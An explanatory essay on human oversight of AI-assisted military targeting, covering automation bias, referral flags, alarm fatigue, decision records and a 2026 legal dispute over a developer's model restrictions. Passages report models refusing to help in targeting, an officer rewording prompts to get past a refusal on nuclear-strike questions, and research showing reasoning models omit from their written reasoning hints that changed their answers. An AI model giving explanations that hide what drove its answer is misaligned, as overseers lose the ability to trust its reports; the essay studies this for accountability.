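Allies word the duty of human judgement differently, so a coalition needs to agree on which standard applies before a target comes up for review. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. A coalition partner's model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, using a picture of daily movements that the partner's analysts built over sixteen hours. The commander has never met those analysts, and first asks whether the team is working to the partner's standard or to Australia's. The target may be lawful under either, but the commander is using review time to find out what the review is supposed to test.

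Default settings can also weaken the power to refuse. Horowitz and Kahn describe two 2003 accidents in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft helped cause three deaths. The units' established practice favoured the automated settings. When a system fires unless somebody intervenes, a crew member who is unsure and takes more time to decide is in effect approving the launch.

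A reviewer may have full authority to say no and still expect to be blamed for using it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who follows personal judgement and turns out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. If an officer refuses a strike on a suspected rocket team and the team later kills six of the officer's own soldiers, everyone will know who refused. If the officer approves the strike and the targets turn out to have been plumbers, the blame will spread across the software, the analysts and the database.

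Refusing a strike might, however, be the safer choice for an officer's career. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, and refusing is a form of inaction. Whether refusing is safer probably depends on the unit. War on the Rocks says that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. If a unit earns points for hits, as some reportedly do, officers who refuse strikes are at a greater disadvantage.

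A tired reviewer also has a reason to approve, unrelated to the target, if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior. Requiring the same short justification for both would remove this difference. The aircraft experiments cannot show how much such pressures matter, because nobody's career depended on the answer.

### Designs that might improve review

A simple way to limit the software's influence is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see its answer. This makes them look at the evidence and makes any disagreement visible. Everyone in the aircraft experiments worked in this order, so without a second group who saw the AI's answer first, the results cannot show whether it reduces automation bias. Participants also rejected correct advice at a high rate, which hints at a drawback, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it.

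Having reviewers judge a target before they see the system's assessment works best when they have something concrete to examine, such as an image of a vehicle. It is harder when the software has picked a person out of a million phone records, because no analyst would otherwise have been looking at that person. The reviewer could read the underlying records with the risk score hidden, but could still partly infer the system's conclusion from the fact that the person was nominated.

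The Cove proposes having a second person review AI-recommended strikes when the collateral damage estimate or the probability of civilian harm exceeds a threshold, or when the recommendation comes from a partner. Each unit would set the threshold, the second person's rank and the longest delay it would tolerate. The Cove does not report a trial of this proposal.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. One reviewer misses 10. If the second works independently and catches 80 per cent of those, only two get through. But if both read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same 10, and the second review then doubles the work without catching any more errors. At 30 minutes each, two reviews of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, equivalent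 to about 42 people working for 24 hours. The second review might do more good if the reviewer used different sources or did not know what the first had decided.

Seeded test cases address a different problem, which is that good software makes reviewers careless. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row will not expect the next to be wrong. A force could therefore insert recommendations it knows are false, block them from reaching a weapon, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of imaginary weapons into scans of real bags.

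Seeding would also measure review directly, but it takes many cases to give a precise result. If a team catches 16 of 20 false recommendations, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 per cent to just over 90. The planted errors must resemble real ones. Reviewers can easily catch a hospital labelled as a barracks, but they could miss that a barracks became a shelter last week. They must also work at their normal pace, or the test will overstate their success rate. Mysyshyn similarly told Congress that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system.

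The experiments provide direct evidence on one design, giving reviewers more information about the recommendation or the system. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and, according to its abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. In the West Point experiment, cadets adjusted their trust to how well tested their adviser was. Neither result shows that explanations help people find errors. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. A fluent explanation of why a warehouse must contain shells can persuade a reviewer even if it contains none.

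*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* concludes that precautions beyond the human operator are possible and sometimes necessary. Gaube and colleagues recommend that somebody monitor a system's results across many cases as well as one at a time. That person could notice that a model had mislabelled forty tractors in the same valley and have it withdrawn there, even though a reviewer who saw only one of the errors might dismiss it as chance.

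Capping the number of recommendations would protect reviewers' time most directly. The force would set a minimum review time per target and accept only as many recommendations as its staff could review at that pace. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target can review 160 a day, so any beyond that would wait until the next day or until more reviewers arrived. None of the experiments described here tested a cap.

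The law of armed conflict would allow a cap on strikes because, as Shereshevsky notes, it permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. He adds that forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. In his illustration, a team that once identified a hundred targets in a year might get fifty a day from an AI system. Reviewing those fifty for half an hour each takes 25 hours, more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. The military objection to a cap is that some targets will be gone by the next day and others are already firing. A cap would need an exception for troops under attack, with its own limits so that hurried units could not use it for ordinary strikes.

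## When a case should be flagged and referred upward

A commander's staff cannot give every target the same scrutiny, so they can use referral flags to halt cases that deserve a closer look or send them to a higher authority. A flag has to do more than display a warning, because people can click past one, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab school strike.

Suppose software nominates a warehouse beside a block of flats as a target, and the newest picture of the warehouse is 100 days old. A working flag detects that the picture is old and stops the strike order. It names the person who must decide, perhaps the senior imagery analyst on duty, and a deputy if that person does not answer. If a commander wants to strike anyway, they must enter a name and a reason before the system releases the order.

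The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a flag. If the strike goes ahead after a ten-minute delay, silence counts as approval, so most strikes should stay blocked until someone releases them. But blocking a strike can also get people killed, for example when the target is a mortar firing at the force's own troops. In that case the commander could give the reason for releasing the strike aloud and have the staff write it down afterwards.

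A referral is useful only if the next person has something the first one lacked, such as time, expertise, another source of information or the authority to refuse. That person is not always the most senior, since a general may know less about a target than the analyst who raised the doubt. Gaube and colleagues list flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways an overseer can intervene, and they describe arrangements in which an operator watches individual outputs while a subject expert reviews the borderline ones.

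### Conditions that should trigger a flag

Protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, are the easiest trigger to program. Software compares the target's position with a list of these sites and flags any target that is on or too close to one, though it would miss a new school that has not yet been added. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks, so flagged cases should go to someone who can judge that with a legal adviser. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes how a system may start to treat all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets if enemy fighters misuse one. A rule that refers every ambulance to a person, whatever the model's confidence score, would guard against this error.

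Casualty cut-off values already trigger referral when expected harm is high, but they usually apply to a single estimate. With a cut-off of five deaths, a strike with an average estimate of four would not be referred, even if it might set off a whole ammunition store. A second limit on the worst plausible outcome would trigger referral in that case.

The right age limit for intelligence depends on what the intelligence is meant to show. A year-old photograph may still be good evidence of how thick a wall is, but last night's photograph is weak evidence of who is inside this morning. The flag should also be based on the date of the evidence for the specific claim, because a fresh image of the warehouse roof makes the file look current even if the only evidence of shells inside is an intercepted call from the spring.

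Low model confidence is hard to use as a trigger for referral. A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 94 of every 100 labels with that score are correct. The score may also cover less than the commander needs to know. A model can assign 0.94 to the label "truck" without having any information about the cargo. Viveros Álvarez adds that the success rates developers advertise can mislead, because some systems keep learning from new data and their error rates shift. A threshold that works when it is set may therefore become unsuitable later.

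In unfamiliar conditions a model may give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so the flag cannot rely on that score. Just Security warns that systems can struggle with terrain or weather that differs from their training data, and may then raise false alarms or miss real threats. A separate program can compare each new image with the training images and flag those that look too different. If a model is known to do badly in certain conditions, such as snow, a force can refer every detection made in them without using such a program. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover", since a person takes over where the system reaches the limit of its competence. They note that the person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely, so a referral should include the evidence.

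Software that combines sources can hide a conflict between them. Suppose an intercept indicates a 95 per cent chance that a warehouse holds shells, but drone video indicates a 45 per cent chance because children keep walking in and out. Software that averages the two will report 70 per cent, which looks like moderate evidence from sources that agree. The software therefore has to compare the sources before combining them, and flag the case if they conflict. It should also check that the sources are independent, because three reports that agree may all come from one informant.

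An analyst's dissent is the only trigger on this list that does not depend on a database or a model, so it is especially valuable when the decisive fact is in neither. One analyst's dissent should be enough to flag a case. The officer who proposed the strike should not be able to dismiss the flag, because that officer would then be ruling on an objection to their own proposal. Some analysts will object too often, but a supervisor can deal with that by reviewing their record over many cases.

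### Fixed rules and statistical referral

A force can write triggers as fixed rules, such as "refer any target within 200 metres of a hospital". Everyone can know such a rule in advance, a legal adviser can read it, and a tester can check whether it works. But fixed rules are crude. A 90-day limit on the age of imagery, for example, treats a 91-day-old image differently from a 90-day-old one, though the two are about equally reliable. People also learn to work around fixed rules. If attacks with five or more expected deaths require a general's approval, a planner may be tempted to split an attack with six expected deaths into two with three each.

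Statistical referral instead uses a model to estimate, from many features at once, the chance that each nomination is wrong. A 60-day-old picture might be acceptable on its own, and so might light snow, but together they might push the estimate high enough for a referral. To build such a model, a force needs records of past nominations and reliable findings about which were wrong. The model will be least trustworthy in conditions those records do not cover, which is when a flag matters most. It is probably sensible to use fixed rules that no score can cancel for hospitals, snow and dissent, and statistical referral for everything else.

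A statistical flag still needs a threshold. One way to set it is to compare what a review costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the nomination is wrong, *C* the cost of a review, *L* the cost of the error and *d* the chance that the review catches it. Reviewing is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, which gives this rule:

refer when p > C ÷ (L × d)

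Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and the force is willing to use up to 50 hours (3,000 minutes) of staff time to prevent one wrongful strike. Any nomination should then go to review if its chance of being wrong is above 20 ÷ (3,000 × 0.8), or about 0.8 per cent.

The threshold also depends on the delay a review causes. If the delay would let an enemy gun fire again, and the force counts that as equal to another 600 minutes, the threshold rises to about 26 per cent. It also rises when reviewers are bad at finding errors. If they catch only 20 per cent of them, the threshold is 3.3 per cent, because most of the effort spent on cases below that level would be wasted. A force that followed the formula without thinking would review fewer cases when its reviewers performed poorly, though it might do better to give them more information.

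### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 20 of the nominations are wrong. The force has a flag that catches 80 per cent of the wrong nominations but is also raised on 10 per cent of the 980 sound ones. It flags 16 errors and 98 sound nominations, 114 cases in total, and misses four errors. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the flagged cases takes 38 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

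Errors are concentrated in the flagged nominations, about 14 per cent of which are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all nominations and about 0.45 per cent of the 886 unflagged ones. But the flag only selects cases for people to examine. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the 16 errors sent to them, they stop about 13, and about seven of the original 20 get through.

With the threshold of 0.8 per cent, the force would review only the flagged cases and not the other 886. Reviewing those as well would take another 295 hours and catch an expected 3.2 of the four remaining errors, or about 92 hours per error caught. If the force valued preventing a wrongful strike at 100 hours of staff time instead of 50, it would review every case under the same rule.

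The rule needs a value for *L* in the same unit as review time, so somebody has to decide how many hours of an officer's time a family is worth. Many people will object to valuing lives this way. The usual reply is that every force makes this trade-off anyway. If a force has the staff to review the other 886 cases but assigns those people different work, it has decided that the different work matters more than preventing one wrongful strike per 92 hours of review. The formula at least makes that choice visible, so others can challenge it.

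That is a fair reply, but the fact that a force already makes this trade-off implicitly does not show that the trade-off is acceptable. The law also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and a check can be feasible even if it is inefficient by this calculation. A force with reviewers available could not excuse skipping a check on the ground that *p* was 0.7 per cent.

The formula is easier to defend for deciding which cases to review first when there are not enough reviewers, because that does not require weighing lives against hours. Suppose one nomination has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and would kill 40 civilians if it were, while another has a 10 per cent chance and would kill one. The expected number of people killed by mistake is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If reviewers are equally likely to catch either error, they should start with the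 first. Comparing lives with other lives is still uncomfortable, but anyone rationing protection has to do it.

### Alarm fatigue

Of the 114 flags in this example, 98 are false. A reviewer who handles 21 flags in a day will see 18 false ones on average. People who hear many false alarms begin to answer them slowly or dismiss them without looking. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospital staff know it well from bedside monitors. It is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because people stop trusting a signal that is usually wrong.

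A force can reduce false flags by making the flag less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors. The table compares three settings, using invented figures for the same 1,000 nominations.

| Setting | Errors flagged, out of 20 | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 294 | 313 | 6% | 104 hours |
| Middle | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% | 38 hours |
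| Strict | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33% | 10 hours |

The sensitive setting misses only one error, but only one in 16 of its flags marks a real error, and its reviewers may become careless. If they catch half of the errors they see, they will stop nine or ten wrongful strikes, fewer than the 13 that attentive reviewers would stop with the middle setting. How many flags a force should raise therefore depends on how its reviewers behave after weeks of false alarms, which it can measure only by testing them.

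Adding triggers produces more false flags. If seven triggers each misfire independently on 2 per cent of sound nominations, together they will flag about 13 per cent of them. Better targeting software also raises the share of flags that are false, because fewer nominations are wrong. If only two of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, the middle setting would still raise about 101 flags, and fewer than two of them would be correct.

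One remedy is to reserve the full halt for a few serious conditions and put other doubts in a queue that reviewers work through in order of risk. A force can also record how often each trigger leads someone to change a decision, and adjust those that almost never do. It should be careful with rare events, since a trigger that flags possible hospitals may still be worth keeping after 200 false alarms because the next flag could be correct. Reviewers also need to hear about the flags that were right, or they will remember only the interruptions.

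### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early system of this kind with funding from the US Army. He described it in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The design was for autonomous weapons, but two of its parts closely match the parts of a referral flag.

The first part is the "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It applies prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition forbids the attack and at least one obligation requires it, so it does not fire when no rule applies. The governor then searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would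 achieve the aim with acceptable harm to civilians. If it finds none, it withholds permission to fire.

The second part, the "responsibility advisor", shows the operator and commander what they will be responsible for before a mission and requires them to accept that responsibility explicitly. Anyone who overrides the governor must also accept responsibility for the override.

Arkin argued that such a machine, while not necessarily perfect, might follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because it would feel no fear or anger and would not need to shoot first to save itself. He and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation, which could show that the rules worked as written but not that a robot could apply them on a real street.

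That gap is the basis of the best-known criticism, from the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who argued that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. The governor can enforce a rule against attacking civilians only if something else has correctly identified them. If the robot's sensors label a farmer with a shovel as a rifleman, the governor will apply the rules for riflemen and may permit the shot. A flag for hospitals has the same weakness if it relies on an incomplete map.

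The proportionality step also depends on a person to tell the governor how much harm the military aim would justify. The responsibility advisor can record that an operator accepted responsibility, but clicking to accept it does not help the operator foresee what the machine will do.

These objections are weaker when applied to a referral flag in a decision support system, because a strike that the system fails to flag still needs a person's approval. However, that person may review the strike less carefully because no flag appeared.

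### Models that object or refuse

Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, so a language model in a targeting system may refuse to answer an officer. A refusal resembles a flag but lacks most of its parts. It stops one answer without naming anyone to decide instead. The officer can reword the question, as Touchent did to get answers about a nuclear strike, or switch to a different model, without anyone else learning of the refusal.

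A refusal can also put civilians at greater risk, for example if a model declines to summarise a report because it mentions bombs, and the report says that families have moved into the warehouse. The model would usually be more useful if it answered and attached an objection, such as that the newest image is 100 days old or that two sources disagree. The force could then send the objection to a named reviewer, as it would any other flag.

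In 2026, the question of who should decide what a model will refuse to do became part of a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Liang reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions on Claude, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

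Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in court. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

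The Pentagon holds that private companies should not limit military operations and that it must be free to use any technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose. The democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. The practical argument is that a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms say "you can't use our software for battlefield management applications" or for developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In his view, a supplier that military contractors cannot use for such work is a risk to the supply chain.

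Michael's description is broader than the two restrictions in most accounts of the dispute, and the difference matters for decision support. A ban on battlefield management might stop Claude from helping an analyst search intelligence reports for a target that a person then approves, while a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, so the broader restriction, if it existed, did not prevent all such work.

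The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the company's technology works. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

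Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law to mean that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

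These rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers and do not settle whether a model should ever decline to help with a strike. The Pentagon is right that a restriction is a poor safeguard if a commander cannot predict it. But Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly, and a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. A force could have the supplier disclose the conditions in which its model performs badly, test those conditions itself, and use them to flag cases for its own officers. This would make refusals more predictable, but it would not resolve the disagreement over uses that Anthropic wants to rule out completely, because an officer could still approve a flagged case.

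### Senator Gillibrand's proposal

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate on 2 June, would make some form of referral compulsory. It would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable person, or a chain of people, for each high-consequence use of AI, including recommending targets for lethal operations. Those people would need "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review".

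The word "uncertainty" could cover low confidence, old intelligence and conflicting sources, and "anomalous outputs" suggests a system behaving strangely in unfamiliar conditions. A neighbouring clause would give the accountable people the authority and "practical ability" to pause or override the system. Another would give them the information needed to understand its recommendations, as far as technically feasible. Just Security counts the referral clause among the stronger provisions on human control in this year's military AI bills.

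The clause does not define how uncertain an output must be to trigger a referral, who should receive the case or how quickly that person must answer. It does not require the strike to wait for an answer, or anyone who overrides a referral to give a reason. All the requirements for accountable decision-makers apply only "as appropriate to the application", which leaves the Pentagon considerable discretion.

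Some of this vagueness is sensible. No single confidence threshold would suit both a drone over snow and a program that searches phone records, and Congress would have to amend any threshold it wrote into law whenever the software changed. But the Pentagon could comply with the clause by setting a threshold so high that it almost never referred a case, or so low that reviewers ignored the flags. Congress could guard against both by requiring the Pentagon to report how many cases it refers and how often a referral changes the decision.

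Gillibrand introduced the bill without co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June largely follows a proposal from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons instead. Liang's summary of the committee's text mentions human supervision, ways to intervene and fail-safe mechanisms, but no procedure for referring doubtful outputs to another person.

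## What oversight bodies need from decision records

A commander may have a good reason to override a referral flag, but nobody can check it six months later unless someone wrote it down. A decision record is everything a force preserves about one decision, including the inputs, the system's outputs, what people did and the reasons they gave. An audit trail keeps these records in time order and shows whether they were later changed. Several bills in Congress would require records of AI-assisted targeting but, according to Just Security, they give little guidance on what a force must keep for others to reconstruct a decision. The contents of a record should depend on who will read it and what they need to find out.

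### Who reads the records

The commander is the first to read the decision record, often within hours. Before a strike, the commander needs to know whether the evidence still holds. Afterwards, the commander needs to know whether the target was what the staff thought it was, because the same software will nominate more targets the next day.

A military investigator reads the record after a strike goes wrong, to establish what happened and whether anyone could have foreseen it. A Just Security article on investigating AI-assisted attacks explains that investigators must work out whether harm came from malice, a technical fault or a systemic problem such as poor training. They must also establish who was supposed to know what, and who could have stopped the attack. A copy of the database is not enough for this, because it does not show what each person saw.

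An inspector general examines how an organisation works, for example whether commanders override too many flags or reviewers get too little time. This requires records in a common format for thousands of decisions, including those that turned out well. A force that keeps full files only on disasters cannot tell how the decisions that led to them differed from its other decisions. Military Times reported that Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that the Pentagon should review whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets accurately. He questioned how far the Pentagon was checking the thousands of strikes it had carried out.

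Legislators decide on funding and policy, so they mostly need totals. The Pentagon has acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The law that mandates the Pentagon's annual casualty reports does not specifically require it to identify whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed at the hearing that Congress add this requirement.

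A court trying an individual needs evidence of what that person knew and intended, of the file's authenticity, and of the person's authority to decide. A login alone does not prove that authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which act without a person approving each step. Technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. A decision record should therefore identify the order that gave the commander the power to approve the strike.

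Families of the dead want to know who carried out the strike, why, and whether anyone will admit it. Someone has to be able to connect each death to a particular strike, though families rarely need the model's version number.

### The duty to investigate

States also have a legal reason to keep records. Under Rule 158 of the Red Cross study of customary law, they must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The law of armed conflict also requires them to stop violations that are not crimes.

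Because civilian deaths can be lawful, an investigator has to determine whether staff foresaw the harm and the law permitted it, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or someone could have foreseen and prevented it, according to Just Security. Only the third possibility points towards a violation. The software makes this harder to judge, because the investigator has to find out what users knew about its weaknesses as well as about the target. The file should therefore include any test results that reached the commander's staff before the strike.

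The law leaves states wide discretion over how to investigate and what counts as sufficient evidence. The ICRC recommends that they "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence. This is hard to do if a force starts collecting only after an allegation, because by then the supplier may have updated the model and newer images may have replaced the ones the model used. Nobody knows at the time of a strike which decisions will later come under suspicion, so the force has to record all of them.

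Just Security also warns against looking only for an individual war criminal. Harm involving AI may be more likely to come from poor training, weak testing or reliance on one kind of data, and an inquiry that finds no guilty person could close without identifying those causes.

### A record for the ammunition store

Suppose the commander approves the night attack on the warehouse beside the block of flats because trucks are due to remove the shells at 4 a.m. The fictional record below contains what the six readers would need.

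| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence and its age | Intercepted call mentioning shells: 3 days. Satellite image of army trucks at the door: 100 days. Drone video of the street: 4 hours. Count of residents: 14 months |
| Databases not searched | Aid agencies' list of shelters; notes by analysts at other commands |
| Software | Image model, version 4.2. Program that combines sources, version 2.1, installed nine days earlier |
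| Settings | Nominate any site that scores 0.80 or more. Casualty cut-off: five deaths |
| Output and confidence | "Truck": 0.94. "Ammunition store": 0.81. Expected deaths at 2 a.m.: four on average, 31 in the worst plausible case |
| Alternatives shown | Wait until mid-morning: one death. Small bomb with delayed fuse: one death, but half the shells may survive |
| Alternatives filtered out | Attack the trucks on the open road after loading; no aircraft on the list at that hour |
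| Flags | 11.40 p.m.: image older than 90 days. 1.26 a.m.: commander releases the case; reason given, "Trucks due at four" |
| Review | Analyst: summary open for 6 minutes, recording of the call not opened. Legal adviser: summary and casualty estimate open for 11 minutes. Commander: summary open for 3 minutes |
| Decision and reasons | 1.29 a.m.: commander approves under the division's standing order. "Loss of shells would cripple the assault. Small bomb too weak. Waiting loses the target" |
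| Outcome | 2.00 a.m.: warehouse burns, no large explosion. 2.30 a.m.: drone video shows no bodies. Sixth day: hospital lists two residents of the flats as dead |

An investigator would notice that the commander's reason for releasing the flag explains the hurry but not why an old image was good enough. The intercepted call was better evidence of shells, but nobody opened the recording. That may have been harmless if the two-line summary was accurate, but the investigator would know to listen to the call.

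The outcome is also unclear, because a fire without a large explosion could mean that the shells burned or that there were none. If staff simply marked the target as destroyed, the record would not show which had happened, and the software's next version might be trained on a mistake labelled as a success.

The entry about the trucks on the road shows why the record should include options the software removed. If an aircraft was in fact available, the commander approved a strike beside people's homes without knowing there was a less dangerous alternative. The inspector general could also compare nominations from the nine days since the update with earlier ones to check whether version 2.1 has labeled too many warehouses as ammunition stores.

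The entry made on the sixth day matters most to the families. Staff should add it below the drone report without erasing that report. The drone report lists no visible bodies and the later entry lists two deaths, so keeping both would show how much the force misses when it counts casualties from the air.

The force should save a copy of each screen as the reviewer saw it. If the file contains only a link to a live map, an investigator who opens it a year later may see a shelter that nobody had marked on the night of the strike.

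### Detecting changes to a record

After a bad strike, someone may be tempted to change the recorded age of an image from 100 days to 10. A hash chain allows others to discover the change, but does not prevent it.

A hash function converts a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so in practice nobody can construct a different file with a matching code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each code from the new record and the code before it:

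h₁ = H(record₁)

h₂ = H(record₂, h₁)

h₃ = H(record₃, h₂)

A toy version multiplies each entry by 7, adds three times the previous code, and keeps the remainder after division by 97 as the new code. If the first entry is 100, there is no previous code to add, so the total is 7 × 100 = 700 and the first code is the remainder, 21.

| Entry | Original value | Original code | Value after tampering | Code after tampering |
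|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of image in days | 100 | 21 | 10 | 70 |
| Expected deaths | 4 | 91 | 4 | 44 |
| Casualty cut-off | 5 | 17 | 5 | 70 |

The culprit changed only the first entry, but all three codes are different. But anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code and present a consistent chain, so the force has to send the latest code at regular intervals to someone outside the chain of command, such as the inspector general. If that office holds code 17 and the chain now ends in 70, somebody has changed the log. The code for a full record reveals nothing useful about its contents, so the force can send it without exposing secrets.

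A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, or reveal that a record was never created. An auditor can look for missing records by comparing the number of records with the number of bombs and missiles units have used, which logistics staff count separately.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Investigators could replace some of these records by running an older program with a fixed formula again on the same data, but this may not work for current AI. At the September hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said that small changes in the inputs can produce substantially different outputs, and that people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

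The simplest reason a replay may fail is that the supplier has retired the model or a live feed has overwritten the video. A language model may also choose its words partly at random, so a replay needs the original random seed, the number that determines those choices.

Even with all of this saved, the hardware can change the result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the total to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run AI models perform huge numbers of additions, in an order that can depend on how many other requests the system is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language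 model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

A replay that differs is therefore not proof of tampering, and the force has to save the original output. Replays can still show how consistently the model nominates the warehouse. If it does so in 97 of 100 runs, the original nomination was typical. If it does so in only 55, the result was close to chance, and the reviewer should have known that. An investigator can also remove the 100-day-old image and run the model again. If the nomination disappears, it depended on evidence already flagged as questionable.

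### Clicks, explanations and secrecy

A log can show that a commander had a summary open for three minutes before clicking "approve", but not whether the commander read it. Time on screen is an upper limit on attention, so twenty seconds is strong evidence of a superficial review, while half an hour could include an unrelated phone call. Typed reasons are better evidence, but people can paste them. An inspector general would learn more from finding the same sentence in 400 records than an investigator would from reading any one of them.

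Explanations written by a language model may leave out what actually produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

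Both models are now old, and exam questions are very different from targeting, so the percentages should not be applied there. But Touchent's 2026 experiment suggests that the problem persists. The language a model reasoned in changed how often it launched a nuclear strike, and a justification that discussed only the military situation would omit that factor. A record should therefore keep the model's explanation as part of its output, and investigators should test the explanation by changing the inputs.

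Secrecy is a harder limit because better software cannot remove it. Even a perfect record is no use to a court or bereaved family that cannot see it. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments.

Even legislators with security clearances can struggle to get access. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that congressional trips to the Middle East command's area have his personal approval, according to *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*, a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. The Pentagon later refused to let senators from both parties visit a base in Qatar. The command counts about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts with members of Congress over the year, but the Pentagon chooses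 what members learn from them.

One partial answer is to prepare different versions of the record for different readers. A cleared investigator would get the whole file, a judge could examine it in a closed hearing, and a family could receive a page that gives the cause of death, any mistake, and whether AI contributed. A historian who receives the full record decades later could use the codes held outside the chain of command to check that it is the one the force made at the time.

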